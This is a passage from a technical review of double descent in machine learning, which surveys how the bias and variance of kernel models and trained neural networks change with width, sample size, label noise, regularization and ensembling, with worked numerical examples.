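Experiments on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, tested the theory using a Gaussian kernel and a small ridge penalty. With added label noise of variance 0.5, the error curves had a peak. Refitting the model about 150 times gave estimates of bias and variance. As the sample size n grew, the bias fell steadily while the variance rose and then fell, which alone produced the peak, as the theory predicts. This is direct evidence for both patterns on real images, although the label noise that made the peak visible was artificial.

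Canatar and colleagues also trained a two-layer network with 50,000 hidden units on 25-dimensional inputs. Its error followed the kernel prediction until the number of examples became large. Beyond that point, the network's finite width mattered and its random initial weights added to the error.

### Inputs with unequal variances

On a sphere all directions are alike, so all functions of the same degree have the same weight, and the model learns them at the same sample size. In real data some directions vary much more than others. *Learning between the peaks* (Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro, 2026) uses the fixed-design decomposition to analyze polynomial kernels on Gaussian inputs in which the variance of the j-th direction is proportional to j^(−a).

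Their starting point is a formula that other researchers had proved for equally scaled inputs. Let sᵢ, between 0 and 1, be the fraction of component i that the model recovers, as in the formula of Canatar and colleagues. For an interpolator, these fractions add up to n, and the variance is

σ²D/(n − D), where D = Σ sᵢ².

Suppose n = 100 and the fractions of the components that the model recovers add up to 100. If it recovers exactly 100 components in full, D = 100 and the variance is infinite. If it recovers 50 components in full and 500 others at a tenth of their size, D = 55 and the variance is 1.2σ². If it recovers 1,000 components at a tenth of their size, D = 10 and the variance is 0.11σ². A peak therefore needs a sharp boundary between the components the model has learned and those it has not. Unequal input variances blur that boundary, because functions of the same degree no longer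 have the same weight.

For *a* between 0 and 1, Rizzi and colleagues found that the variance still peaks when *n* is proportional to a whole-number power of *d*. As *a* grows, the peaks become lower and shift to slightly smaller *n*, and they disappear as *a* approaches 1.

The bias drops between variance peaks if the true function depends mostly on the high-variance directions. The model can then learn the function's degree-m part with a number of examples proportional to d^(m(1−a)), instead of the dᵐ required when inputs are equally scaled. With a = 0.25 and d = 100, that is about 1,000 examples for the quadratic part instead of 10,000 (leaving out constants). The few components that matter for the true function have large weights, so the model learns them early with little added variance. The many remaining components of the same degree still cause a variance peak later, when n reaches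 dᵐ, but learning them barely reduces the bias. If the true function does not favor the high-variance directions, the bias still drops at the peaks.

When a exceeds 1, a few directions account for most of the input variance, and the number of dimensions hardly matters. The variance of the interpolator then settles at a constant proportional to σ²(a − 1), whatever the sample size. With a fixed penalty added to the summed squared error, the estimator's variance falls roughly as n^(−(1−1/a)), for example as 1/√n when a = 2. The variance has no peak in either case.

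These results may help explain the steadily falling MNIST curve that Liu and colleagues reported. Liang and Rakhlin plotted the eigenvalues of the MNIST pixel covariance and found that they decay quickly, the condition under which variance peaks shrink. But MNIST pixels are far from Gaussian, and none of these studies measured the variance on MNIST as a function of a.

### Predicting learning curves from the data

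To use any of these formulas on a real dataset, one needs the weights and eigenfunctions of the kernel on that dataset. Canatar and colleagues computed them numerically from the table K, which becomes expensive when n is large. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, replaced this computation with a simple rule. They treat the inputs as if they were Gaussian. The eigenfunctions are then products of Hermite polynomials (the natural polynomials for Gaussian data) in the principal directions of the data, and the weight of such a product is

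(a constant for its degree) × (the variance of each direction in the product, multiplied together).

Suppose the strongest direction has variance 0.1, a weak one has variance 0.005, and the degree constants are equal. The square of the strong direction gets weight 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, more than the weak direction's 0.005, so the model learns a quadratic function of the strong direction before a linear function of the weak one. The same effect lets the bias drop between the peaks in the analysis of Rizzi and colleagues, who rely on a conjectured version of this rule for functions that depend on a single direction of the input.

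Karkada and colleagues predicted learning curves for several kernels on CIFAR-5m (an enlarged relative of CIFAR-10), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. To make these predictions, they measured only the covariance of the inputs and the polynomial components of the true function, then put these into the known formula for test error. The predictions were close to the measured curves, but this does not separately confirm the predicted variance because they compared total test error.

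The rule fails when the kernel is too narrow, because the weights no longer shrink fast enough from one degree to the next. It is also less accurate for kernels with a kink, such as the Laplace kernel, when the data have few effective dimensions. It requires roughly Gaussian inputs. The rule was more accurate on complex images than on simple ones, and its accuracy fell from CIFAR to SVHN, MNIST and ordinary tabular data. It is therefore least reliable on the kind of tabular dataset where Liu and colleagues saw a bell-shaped error curve.

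Karkada and colleagues proved the rule for Gaussian inputs in two limiting cases, one of them a very wide Gaussian kernel. To test whether it extends to networks whose features change during training, they trained three-layer networks on single polynomial functions of Gaussian data and of CIFAR-5m images and recorded how long each took to reach a fixed error. The training time was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the polynomial's predicted weight, so networks outside the lazy regime learned these functions in the order that kernel theory predicts.

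## Measured bias and variance in trained neural networks

The exact formulas apply to models whose features stay fixed, or nearly fixed, during training. For a network that learns its features from the data, researchers have to measure bias and variance by training many copies and comparing their predictions. In image classifiers, most of these measurements agree with the hypothesis that as networks get wider, bias falls while variance rises and then falls. The effect of depth is less clear, and nobody appears to have made the same measurements on large language models.

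### Estimating variance from disjoint halves

Variance is defined over many training sets, but researchers usually have only one. Yang and colleagues split it at random into parts, usually halves, and train one copy of the network on each. Because the parts share no examples, they behave like independent training sets, though smaller than the original. For a classifier, the error is the squared distance between the predicted class probabilities and the target, a list with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere.

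Suppose a test image shows a cat and the classes are cat, dog and bird. One copy outputs (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the other (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). Their squared errors are 0.06 and 0.62, so the estimated risk is 0.34. The average prediction is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and each copy's output is at a squared distance of 0.08 from it.

The unbiased estimator of variance divides the total distance, 0.16, by the number of copies minus one, which gives 0.16. Dividing by two would give an estimate that is too low on average, because the copies are compared with their own average. Subtracting the variance from the copies' average error, 0.34, gives a bias of 0.18. Measuring the distance from the average prediction to the target directly would give 0.26, which is too high on average because an average of two copies still has half the variance of one.

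With two copies, the subtraction has a simple meaning. If e₁ and e₂ are the copies' errors, then

estimated bias = (‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖²)/2 − ‖e₁ − e₂‖²/2 = e₁ · e₂.

In the example, the errors are (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1) and (−0.6, 0.5, 0.1), and their dot product is 0.12 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.18. The bias estimate is therefore large when independently trained copies make the same mistakes, and the variance estimate is large when their mistakes differ.

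A single test image gives a very noisy estimate, so the method averages over the whole test set and over several random splits of the training data. New splits reuse the same training images, which limits how much they help. Splitting the data into more parts gives more trained copies of the network but leaves each copy with less data. The method also treats the test labels as the truth, so any noise in them counts as bias. This noise adds the same amount at every model size, so it doesn't change the shape of the bias curve.

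### The version for cross-entropy

Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class. Yang and colleagues use a decomposition that fits this loss. The average prediction π̄ is now a geometric mean: average the logarithms of the copies' probabilities π, exponentiate, and rescale so that the results add up to 1. Then

expected cross-entropy = −log π̄(true class) + E[KL(π̄ ‖ π)].

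The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

If two copies of a network output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) on a two-class problem where the first class is correct, their cross-entropies are 0.105 and 0.693, which average 0.399. The geometric means of the two probabilities for each class are 0.671 and 0.224, which become (0.75, 0.25) when rescaled to sum to 1. The bias is −log 0.75 = 0.288, and the variance is the rest of the average cross-entropy, 0.112.

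This estimate understates the variance and overstates the bias. As with squared error, the average comes from the same few copies, so it lies closer to them than the average over all possible training sets would. For squared error, dividing by the number of copies minus one corrects this exactly, but Yang and colleagues had no such correction for cross-entropy. When they repeated a five-way split up to four times, each repetition lowered the bias curve and raised the variance curve, but the shapes stayed the same. The error should be largest where the copies disagree most, so it would tend to flatten a variance peak and add a false bump to the bias, which works against the pattern they report.

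### The measurements of 1992

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) reported the best-known early measurements in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*. They used 1,200 handwritten digits from 12 people, stored as black-and-white 16 × 16-pixel images, and made the task harder by flipping each pixel with a probability of 20%. They set aside 600 digits for testing and drew training sets of 200 from the rest. They trained 50 two-layer networks at each size except the largest, 24 hidden units, where they trained 10.

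Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) concluded that bias falls and variance rises with the number of hidden units, but their own plot showed variance dipping in the largest networks. They attributed the dip to convergence problems and perhaps to early stopping, since they had ended training at whichever step gave the lowest total error for each size. Early stopping was a plausible cause because variance in their experiments also depended on training time. As a network with four hidden units trained, its bias fell and its variance rose steadily, and total error was lowest after only about 100 steps.

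In his master's thesis, *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019), Neal reads the same plot differently. The variance falls over roughly the last two thirds of the range of sizes, which is too much of the range to call a dip at the end. It also falls between 7 and 15 hidden units in one of the two artificial tasks, where the networks had to separate points above a wavy line from points below it.

The counting rule from the first section gives a reason to take this fall seriously. Fitting 200 digits with ten outputs each means matching 2,000 numbers. A network with 256 inputs and H hidden units has 257H + 10(H + 1) = 267H + 10 parameters, which reaches 2,000 between 7 and 8 hidden units. The variance began to fall near that point, about a third of the way to 24 hidden units. The match is only suggestive, because networks that stop training early need not fit their training data exactly. Still,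 the 1992 experiment may have recorded a unimodal variance that its designers explained away.

### Wide networks without regularization

Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, returned to the question with much wider networks. They trained fully connected networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They also used two small tasks, one with 100 MNIST images and one with 80 noisy points from a sine curve. To isolate the effect of width, they left out weight decay (a ridge penalty on all the weights), dropout and data augmentation. They generally kept training long after the networks classified every training example correctly.

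For each width, they drew 50 bootstrap training sets (sampled with replacement from the original set) and trained a network on each. Both bias and variance fell as width increased on every task. Training with other optimizers or stopping early did not change the trend in variance. On the 100 images, however, the bias fell steadily only when they tuned the step size separately for each width instead of using one step size for all networks.

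They then separated two sources of variance by training 10 networks from different random seeds on each of 10 training sets. The variance due to optimization is the scatter across seeds for a given training set, averaged over training sets. The variance due to sampling is the scatter across training sets after averaging over seeds. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the optimization variance fell with width once the networks had more than enough parameters, while the sampling variance rose slowly and levelled off. The exact results for random features follow the same pattern. This split counts the interaction between weights and data as optimization variance, so it does not show that the seeds alone are responsible for that part.

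These networks were probably too wide to show clearly the rise in variance that the unimodal account predicts, so a variance that only falls is weak evidence against that account. For the 100 MNIST images, the counting rule gives 1,000 numbers to match, and a network with two hidden units has 1,600 parameters. The rule is crude for such narrow networks, but it suggests that nearly all the widths lay past the threshold. Yang and colleagues point out that some of the 2018 curves show a rise before the fall. Neal later linked this early hump to the transition to exact fitting.

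Unlike disjoint halves, bootstrap sets overlap. Each contains about 63% of the original examples, and two sets have about 40% of the original examples in common. Bootstrap measurements from a single original dataset therefore miss the variance from drawing that dataset and count it as bias, so their absolute levels of bias and variance are not comparable with those from disjoint halves.

### Varying the width of deep networks

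Yang and colleagues made the most extensive measurements. Their main experiment used ResNet-34, a 34-layer convolutional network for images, and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The network's four stages have w, 2w, 4w and 8w filters. Yang and colleagues varied w from 2 to 64; the usual value for CIFAR-10 is 16. For each width, they randomly split the images into two halves of 25,000 and trained one network on each half. They did this for three random splits, which gave six networks per width.

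Training ran for 500 passes through the data with a weight decay of 0.0005. The networks minimized the squared error between their output probabilities and the target, instead of the usual cross-entropy, so that the ordinary bias-variance decomposition applied to the training loss.

Bias fell steadily with width, while variance rose to a single peak and then fell. Because the variance was small relative to the bias, their sum fell steadily, with no double descent. The table shows how the total loss behaved in several other settings, all of which also had falling bias and a single variance peak.

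| Data | Network | Loss | Images per model | Models per width | Test loss as width grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | Squared | 25,000 | 6 | Falls |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNeXt-29 | Squared | 25,000 | 6 | Falls |
| MNIST | One hidden layer | Squared | 10,000 | 5 | Falls |
| Fashion-MNIST | One hidden layer | Squared | 10,000 | 5 | Falls |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | Cross-entropy | 10,000 | 20 | Rises, then falls |
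| CIFAR-10, noisy labels | ResNet-34 | Squared | 10,000 | 5 | Falls, rises, falls |

ResNeXt-29 is a variant of ResNet that splits each layer into parallel branches, and Fashion-MNIST is a dataset of small clothing images. The same shapes appeared with VGG-11, an older convolutional network, and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

Double descent appeared only with noisy training labels. Yang and colleagues gave each label a 10% or 20% chance of being replaced by a class chosen at random from all ten. Since a random class is correct one time in ten, about 9% or 18% of the labels ended up wrong. The noise increased the variance so much that its rise outweighed the fall in bias.

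With cross-entropy, the variance was large enough to produce a bell-shaped loss even without added label noise. One plausible reason is that cross-entropy has no upper limit for a confident mistake, whereas the squared error between two lists of probabilities can't exceed 2, so two copies of the network that confidently disagree add far more to the cross-entropy. The estimator understates this variance, so the variance's true share of the loss was probably larger.

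Smaller training sets raised both bias and variance. With 10,000 images per model, a weight decay of 0.0005 gave lower variance than 0.0001, though the variance had one peak at both settings. This is consistent with the conjecture that regularization reduces variance in wide networks. But weight decay isn't necessary for the decrease, because variance also fell in the networks that Neal and his co-authors trained without it.

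### Depth and corrupted images

Yang and colleagues compared ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers, all built from the same type of block, and found that bias fell with depth while variance rose. The differences in variance, around 0.01, were small relative to the changes in bias, so deeper networks usually had lower total error. At large widths, however, the 50-layer network had slightly higher bias than the shallower ones, which the researchers attribute to difficulty in training it. At each depth, variance still had a single peak as width increased. Deeper networks also had lower bias and higher variance when built from bottleneck blocks, the type that standard 50-layer ResNets use.

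Neal and colleagues also found that depth and width affected variance differently. The two sets of experiments support a hypothesis about width, but neither shows that variance eventually falls as layers are added. Yang and colleagues suggest that adding layers to very deep networks might eventually make predictions worse.

They also tested the networks from the main experiment on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and simulated weather. Bias and variance were both higher than on clean images, but most of the additional error was bias. Networks trained on different halves of the data tended to make the same mistakes on corrupted images, so averaging their predictions would not correct them.

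### Where the variance peaks

The hypothesis links the variance peak to the width at which a network can first fit its training data. Yang and colleagues plot training error beside the variance for this comparison, but their text gives no width for the peak or for exact fitting. In *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2021), Yu, Yang and colleagues, largely the same group, describe the peak in the earlier paper as occurring at the interpolation threshold.

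The experiments by Yu and colleagues are a second test of the link, because they keep the network fixed and make the data harder to fit. The researchers used adversarial training, in which an algorithm alters each training image, within a set limit ε, to make the network's loss as large as possible, and the network trains on the altered image. A larger ε makes the training set harder to fit. They increased ε for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and for other ResNets on CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They used disjoint halves, as before, to estimate the variance on ordinary test images.

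As ε grew, bias rose steadily and made up most of the error, while variance rose and then fell. Variance peaked near the point where the network could no longer fit its altered training images, defined as the smallest ε with more than 2% training error on those images. Stopping training early moved both the peak and this threshold to smaller values of ε. The 2% cut-off is a convention, and error on test images was still far from zero, but the peak was close to the threshold on all three image datasets.

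When the researchers added random noise to the images and redrew it for each training batch, the variance again rose and then fell. When they added the noise once, before training, both bias and variance only rose. One likely explanation is that a large network can memorize a fixed set of noisy images, however strong the noise, and so never crosses the threshold. Noise that changes throughout training is much harder to memorize.

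In these experiments, a fixed network crosses the threshold in the opposite direction, from fitting its data to failing to fit it. Variance peaks around the threshold in both directions, so the peak does not depend on anything specific to adding filters.

### What a few copies on half the data can't settle

Because the data was split, the ResNet-34 curves are for networks trained on 25,000 images, whereas the standard CIFAR-10 network trains on 50,000. Doubling the data should move the peak to a larger model. If the threshold grows in proportion to the number of examples, and the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width, the peak for the full dataset should be at a width about 1.4 times as large.

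The number of copies is also small. Yang and colleagues checked the estimator with ResNet-18 by dividing the training data into two parts and estimating bias and variance separately on each. Averaged over widths, the two results differed by 0.6% for bias and 3% for variance. This is good evidence that the overall shapes are not due to the particular sample. However, an average over widths reveals little about the error at any one width, so the exact position of the peak is less certain than its existence. Several of the additional experiments used only one five-way split per width.

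The estimated variance combines the effects of different training images with those of any differences in initial weights and image order between runs. As with random features, a large variance near the threshold is therefore not enough to determine which of these caused it.

Widening a network changes several things, including how easily training reaches zero error, how far the features move, and how strongly a given weight decay acts. We therefore can't tell which of these makes the variance fall just because variance and exact fitting change together. The label-noise experiment comes closer to a causal test of the other half of the hypothesis, that larger variance produces double descent, because the researchers changed the labels and kept the widths the same.

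### Bias and variance image by image

All of these measurements average over the test set. Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2023), in *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off*, computed squared bias and variance for each test image separately. They trained between 10 and 100 networks per setting on bootstrap samples of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Squared bias and variance were nearly equal for images that the networks classified correctly, but bias was larger than variance for misclassified images.

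On a logarithmic scale, a straight line relating bias to variance across images explained between 97.7% and 99.6% of the variation in variance for four ResNets, with slopes from 0.88 to 0.96. The pattern hardly changed when the researchers trained all copies on the same data, so that only the initial weights and the order of the batches differed. It was absent in very small networks. It also did not hold when they decomposed cross-entropy instead of squared error, so it depends partly on the definition of variance.

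Chen and colleagues also averaged bias and variance over the test set for eight sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-10, with 50 networks at each size. Bias fell steadily and variance had one peak, which confirms the earlier finding by a different method and with many more copies. But the first five sizes widen an eight-layer network, while the last three deepen it to 20, 56 and 110 layers. Yang and colleagues found that depth raises variance, so a single curve through both changes is weaker evidence about the effect of either.

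One explanation for the alignment is calibration, which means that predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. Suppose each copy puts all its probability on a single class. For a group of images, 90% of the copies predict "cat" and 10% predict "dog". If the average prediction is calibrated, 90% of these images are cats. The variance for every image is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The squared bias is 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 for a cat and 2 × 0.9² = 1.62 for a dog. Averaged over the group, the squared bias is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.18, the same as the variance. If the copies are less confident, the squared bias exceeds the variance by an amount that measures their uncertainty.

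This argument gives equality only on average over a group. In the example, the bias for the correctly classified cats is a ninth of the variance, so calibration alone does not explain why the two match for individual images. The second explanation uses neural collapse, the tendency of a classifier's last-layer features to cluster around one point per class late in training. For two classes and an assumed form of feature noise, it implies that squared bias is at most about three times the variance. The lower limit on that ratio becomes very loose as the networks grow more confident.

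Chen and colleagues suggest that the alignment explains the limited variance of large networks, because bias sets an upper bound on variance at every image. But this constraint does not explain why either quantity is small. If both reflect how difficult an image is, they would rise and fall together without one controlling the other. Whatever its cause, the alignment has a practical use. Measuring variance requires no labels, so one could estimate test error on unlabelled images from how much several networks disagree.

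### Transformers and larger models

The evidence so far comes almost entirely from image classifiers. The largest networks that researchers have retrained to measure bias and variance appear to be the diffusion U-Nets, from a series of up to 240 million parameters. Their bias rose before the variance peak. Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, by training copies on separate data across a range of model sizes.

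*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits the errors of language models into bias and variance, partly with the same formula for cross-entropy, but its variance is the inconsistency of one model's answers. Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and sampled at least 30 answers to each question, usually varying only the random seed and, on two benchmarks, the worked examples in the prompt. A model that always gave the same answer to a question would have zero variance in this sense, even if retraining it on other data would change that answer completely.

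Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer. Among the Qwen3 models, which range up to 32 billion parameters, this share fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, with considerable noise. Since variance's share can rise while total error falls, these results neither support nor contradict the kind of variance peak seen when networks are retrained.

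Pretraining is expensive, which is an obvious obstacle to the missing experiment. *PolyPythias* (2025) comes closer to it, with fifty pretraining runs of small language models that allow comparisons between random seeds. At each model size, accuracy on standard benchmarks was generally consistent across seeds. The two exceptions were both models with 410 million parameters, and both had sudden spikes in their loss. But the spread of accuracy scores doesn't measure the variance of predictions, because two models can answer the same number of questions correctly and still disagree on many of them. The variance can therefore be large even when the scores are close.

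## Experiments that enlarge, shrink or remove the peak

If variance causes the peak in test error, changing the variance should change the peak. Researchers have tried this by corrupting labels, adding data, training for longer, penalizing large weights and averaging several networks. Most results fit this explanation, but most of these changes can also alter bias, and few of the experiments measured bias and variance separately. Rival explanations therefore often predict the same outcome.

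### Effective model complexity

The number of parameters can't locate the peak on its own, because what a network can fit also depends on how one trains it. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, therefore define the effective model complexity (EMC) of a training procedure as the largest number of examples that it can fit almost perfectly:

EMC = max { n : average training error on n examples ≤ ε }.

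The procedure includes the architecture, the optimizer, the number of training steps and any penalty. The interpolation threshold is the point where EMC equals n. Researchers can cross it by widening the network, training it for longer or changing the data.

Their hypothesis covers neural networks trained on natural data. When EMC is sufficiently far below or above n, any change that raises it lowers the test error. When EMC is close to n, such a change may lower or raise the test error.

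The effective model complexity hypothesis is hard to test because Nakkiran and colleagues set ε to 0.1 as a rule of thumb and don't formally define "sufficiently". They also don't know what determines the width of the critical interval around n, so one can attribute any unexpected rise in error to that interval after the fact. In the weak-features model of linear regression, for example, the excess risk rises from the first added feature. If the hypothesis covered that model, the critical interval would have to include every size below the threshold.

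EMC also predicts only where a peak might occur, not how high it will be or whether it consists of bias or variance. It does improve on older complexity measures, such as Rademacher complexity, which reflects how well a model can fit random labels. Those measures don't depend on the true labels or the training procedure, so they can't explain why label noise or longer training moves the peak.

### Corrupting the labels

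Adding label noise is the most direct way to raise variance. Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs. Before training, they changed each label to a random wrong class with a fixed probability of up to 20%. With clean labels, test error plateaued near the interpolation threshold. Noise turned the plateau into a peak, which grew higher and moved to wider networks as the noise increased. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports the same changes in the peak's height and position.

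Some networks had a peak even with clean labels, including ResNets and smaller convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 and transformers trained to translate. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore regard label noise as a stand-in for anything in the data that the model can't represent. If a fixed but very complicated rule determined which labels were wrong, a perfect predictor would make no errors, but a network unable to learn the rule should behave exactly as it does with random noise. In a fixed-design decomposition, the peak would count entirely as bias, because the labels would contain nothing random to redraw.

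In linear regression with fixed inputs, more label noise raises the variance and leaves the bias unchanged. In networks, label noise also makes the training set harder to fit, which moves the threshold, and it can change the network's average prediction. With 20% noise, a network that learned the noisy label probabilities perfectly would give the true class a probability of 0.8 and each of the other nine about 0.022. Its squared error against the clean label would be 0.044 for every training set, so it would count as bias. This bias wouldn't affect the error rate, because the true class would still have the highest probability. Yang and his co-authors measured bias and variance separately, so their label-noise run is stronger evidence on this point.

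Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, varied the label noise in networks with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 MNIST images, and in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. More noise gave a higher peak in both. With the original MNIST labels the peak was very small, and they attribute it to mistakes in those labels. In networks below the threshold size, however, label noise lowered the test error on MNIST.

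They also measured how much networks with different initial weights disagreed after training on the same data. For each test image, they found its nearest neighbor in one network's hidden layer and checked how close that neighbor was in another's. The disagreement rose to a peak and fell along with the test error. This measure compares hidden representations instead of predictions and leaves out the variance from drawing new data. But it is direct evidence that networks near the threshold depend unusually strongly on their random initial weights.

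Belkin and his co-authors offer a rival account, in which larger models can reach simpler solutions, and it also predicts the effect of label noise. In *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*, a 2019 blog post, Evan Hubinger adds that perhaps only one solution fits the data at the threshold, and that with noisy labels this solution is likely to be a bad one. Wilson similarly argues that larger models in the second descent can be more compressible while fitting the data equally well.

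The two accounts are compatible. In linear regression, extra features reduce both the norm and the variance of the minimum-norm solution, so an experiment that adds label noise can't distinguish between the accounts.

### Adding training examples

More data moves the threshold to larger models, so a model that was past it can end up on the peak. Nakkiran and colleagues trained six-layer transformers to translate German into English, using either 4,000 or 18,000 examples. The larger dataset generally lowered the test loss but moved the peak to larger models. For a range of sizes, transformers trained on 18,000 examples had a higher test loss than those trained on 4,000.

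The effect was weaker in five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels. At some widths, doubling or even quadrupling the data brought no improvement. Networks well below or well above the threshold still improved with more data.

In linear regression, the bias never rises as the training set grows, so any increase in error must come from variance. Nakkiran and colleagues measured only total error in the transformers, so it is unclear whether variance also causes the increase there. The simplicity account also predicts an increase in error, because a network of fixed size has fewer ways to fit a larger training set.

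### Training for longer

Longer training also raises effective model complexity, because a network that can't fit its data after 10 passes may fit it after 1,000. With 20% label noise on CIFAR-10, Nakkiran and colleagues found that as training continued, the test error of large ResNets fell, rose around the time the network began to fit all its training labels, and fell again. In medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the data, the error fell and then rose. In small networks it fell throughout. Large networks showed double descent with three optimizers and three step-size schedules.

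No clean-label setting with reported results over training time showed a second descent, even where the error peaked as a function of width. This suggests that the training-time peak may have a separate cause.

A linear model shows what that cause could be. Gradient descent learns each direction in the data at its own rate a, and after time t it has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−at). If b² is the signal in that direction and v is the variance that the fully fitted noise would cause, the direction contributes

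b²e^(−2at) + v(1 − e^(−at))²

to the excess risk. The first term is bias, which only falls. The second is variance from label noise, which only rises. Yet the total over several directions can have two descents. In this invented example, one direction has b² = 1 and a = 1, another has b² = 3 and a = 0.001, and both have v = 1.

| Training time | Bias | Variance from label noise | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
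| 0 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.7 | 3.24 | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| 7 | 2.96 | 1.00 | 3.96 |
| 1,400 | 0.18 | 1.57 | 1.75 |

The risk rises between times 0.7 and 7 because the model fits noise in the fast direction before it has learned much in the slow one. It then falls because the bias shrinks faster than the variance grows. With clean labels, v is zero and the risk only falls.

Heckel and Yilmaz proposed this kind of explanation for convolutional networks, whose parts learn at different speeds. It predicts a peak during training without any fall in variance, so such a peak alone doesn't support the hypothesis of unimodal variance. But a real network's features change as it trains, so its variance could still fall late in training. Testing this would require measuring bias and variance throughout.

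Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, examined the training-time peak more closely by tracking the loss separately on correctly and wrongly labelled images. They trained fully connected networks with two, four and six hidden layers on CIFAR-10, with 30% of the labels changed to a wrong class. The largest network learned only the correct labels for the first 100 passes through the data. It also learned the wrong labels from then until about pass 7,000, and its test loss rose. The test loss then fell until training ended at pass 100,000, even though the network now fitted the wrong labels well.

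The two smaller networks showed no second descent, even after a million passes, though they fitted the training data about as well as the largest. Fitting the noise is therefore not enough to produce a second descent. Even the smallest network had about 3.7 million parameters, compared with 500,000 target numbers (50,000 images with ten classes each), so by the counting rule all three were well past the threshold.

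Kubo and colleagues describe the three networks' behavior as consistent with the 2019 patterns, but the two smaller networks don't match them. The test loss rose in the smallest network but not in the middle one, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues found the rise in medium-sized networks. The studies also used different measures, and cross-entropy can rise while the error rate falls if a network becomes more confident in its remaining mistakes.

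Kubo and colleagues propose that large networks handle correctly and wrongly labelled images along separate internal paths. The hidden activations for the two groups moved apart as the networks learned the wrong labels. One neuron in the second layer of the largest network also became extremely active around the time the second descent began. They suggest the neuron compresses the image patterns into a small part of the network, which leaves the rest free to memorize noise. The evidence for this is mainly that the timing matches. They didn't retrain the networks on other samples, so the study can't show whether variance fell.

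### Tuning the penalty

In linear regression with uncorrelated features, the best ridge penalty removes the sample-size peak. In the earlier example with 100 features, at 98 training examples and with the inputs held fixed, this penalty cuts the variance from 98 to about 0.7 and raises the bias from 0.1 to about 1.1. Because the bias rises, the fall in risk must come from the lower variance.

In their 2020 paper on optimal regularization, Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether tuning the penalty also removes the peak in more realistic models. With 30 features, half of them with ten times the variance of the others, unpenalized regression had peaks at 15 and 30 examples. A penalty tuned for each sample size removed both. Tuning also removed the peaks for random ReLU features on Fashion-MNIST, whether they varied the number of features or the number of examples.

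"Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent" reports experiments on five-layer convolutional networks, which show double descent on CIFAR-100 even with clean labels. Each network was trained for a million steps of stochastic gradient descent, with different amounts of weight decay. With little or no weight decay, the test error had a peak. With the best weight decay for each width, it fell almost steadily as the networks grew. No single value was best at every width, so a peak may still appear if weight decay stays fixed as a model is enlarged.

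The network experiment measured only test error, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from lower variance. The simplicity account also predicts the improvement, since a penalty on large weights is an explicit preference for simpler solutions. The EMC hypothesis allows for it too, because a strong enough penalty stops the network from fitting its training data.

Changing the penalty can also create a peak. In their 2019 experiments, Nakkiran and colleagues varied the weight decay of ResNet-18 networks trained on noisy CIFAR-10 labels and saw double descent as it changed. Strong weight decay kept EMC below n, weak weight decay allowed exact fitting, and test error was high at intermediate values.

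Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a counterexample in which more data hurts even with the best ridge penalty. In it, 98% of examples involve only one feature and have an output of exactly 1. The other 2% involve only a second feature, and their output is 20 or −20 at random. The lowest achievable excess risk rises from about 0.157 with one training example to about 0.179 with two. Two examples can include one of each kind, and a single penalty then has to suit both a feature whose output has no noise and a feature whose output is only noise.

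Early stopping works much like a penalty. With the best stopping time, most of the 2019 peaks disappeared, and Nakkiran and colleagues found no case in which more data hurt. However, the error of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with clean labels still showed double descent as the width grew. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that one shouldn't expect double descent when training uses both early stopping and stochastic gradient descent. The ResNet-18 experiment used the Adam optimizer, so it doesn't contradict that claim, but it shows that early stopping alone doesn't always remove the peak.

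### Averaging several networks

Of these experiments, averaging comes closest to changing only the variance, because averaging K fully independent networks divides the variance by K and leaves the bias unchanged. The simplicity account does not obviously explain why averaging several bad solutions should produce a good one.

Nakkiran and colleagues had five ResNet-18 networks vote on the class of each CIFAR-10 test image. The vote helped most near the interpolation threshold, as the variance account predicts. All five trained on the same images, but each had its own random draw of 15% wrong labels, so the vote averaged out label noise as well as differences between initial weights. Label noise can't be averaged out this way with only one set of noisy labels. Also, combining K networks divides the variance by K exactly only for averaged predictions under squared error. The rule holds loosely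 for votes and error rates.

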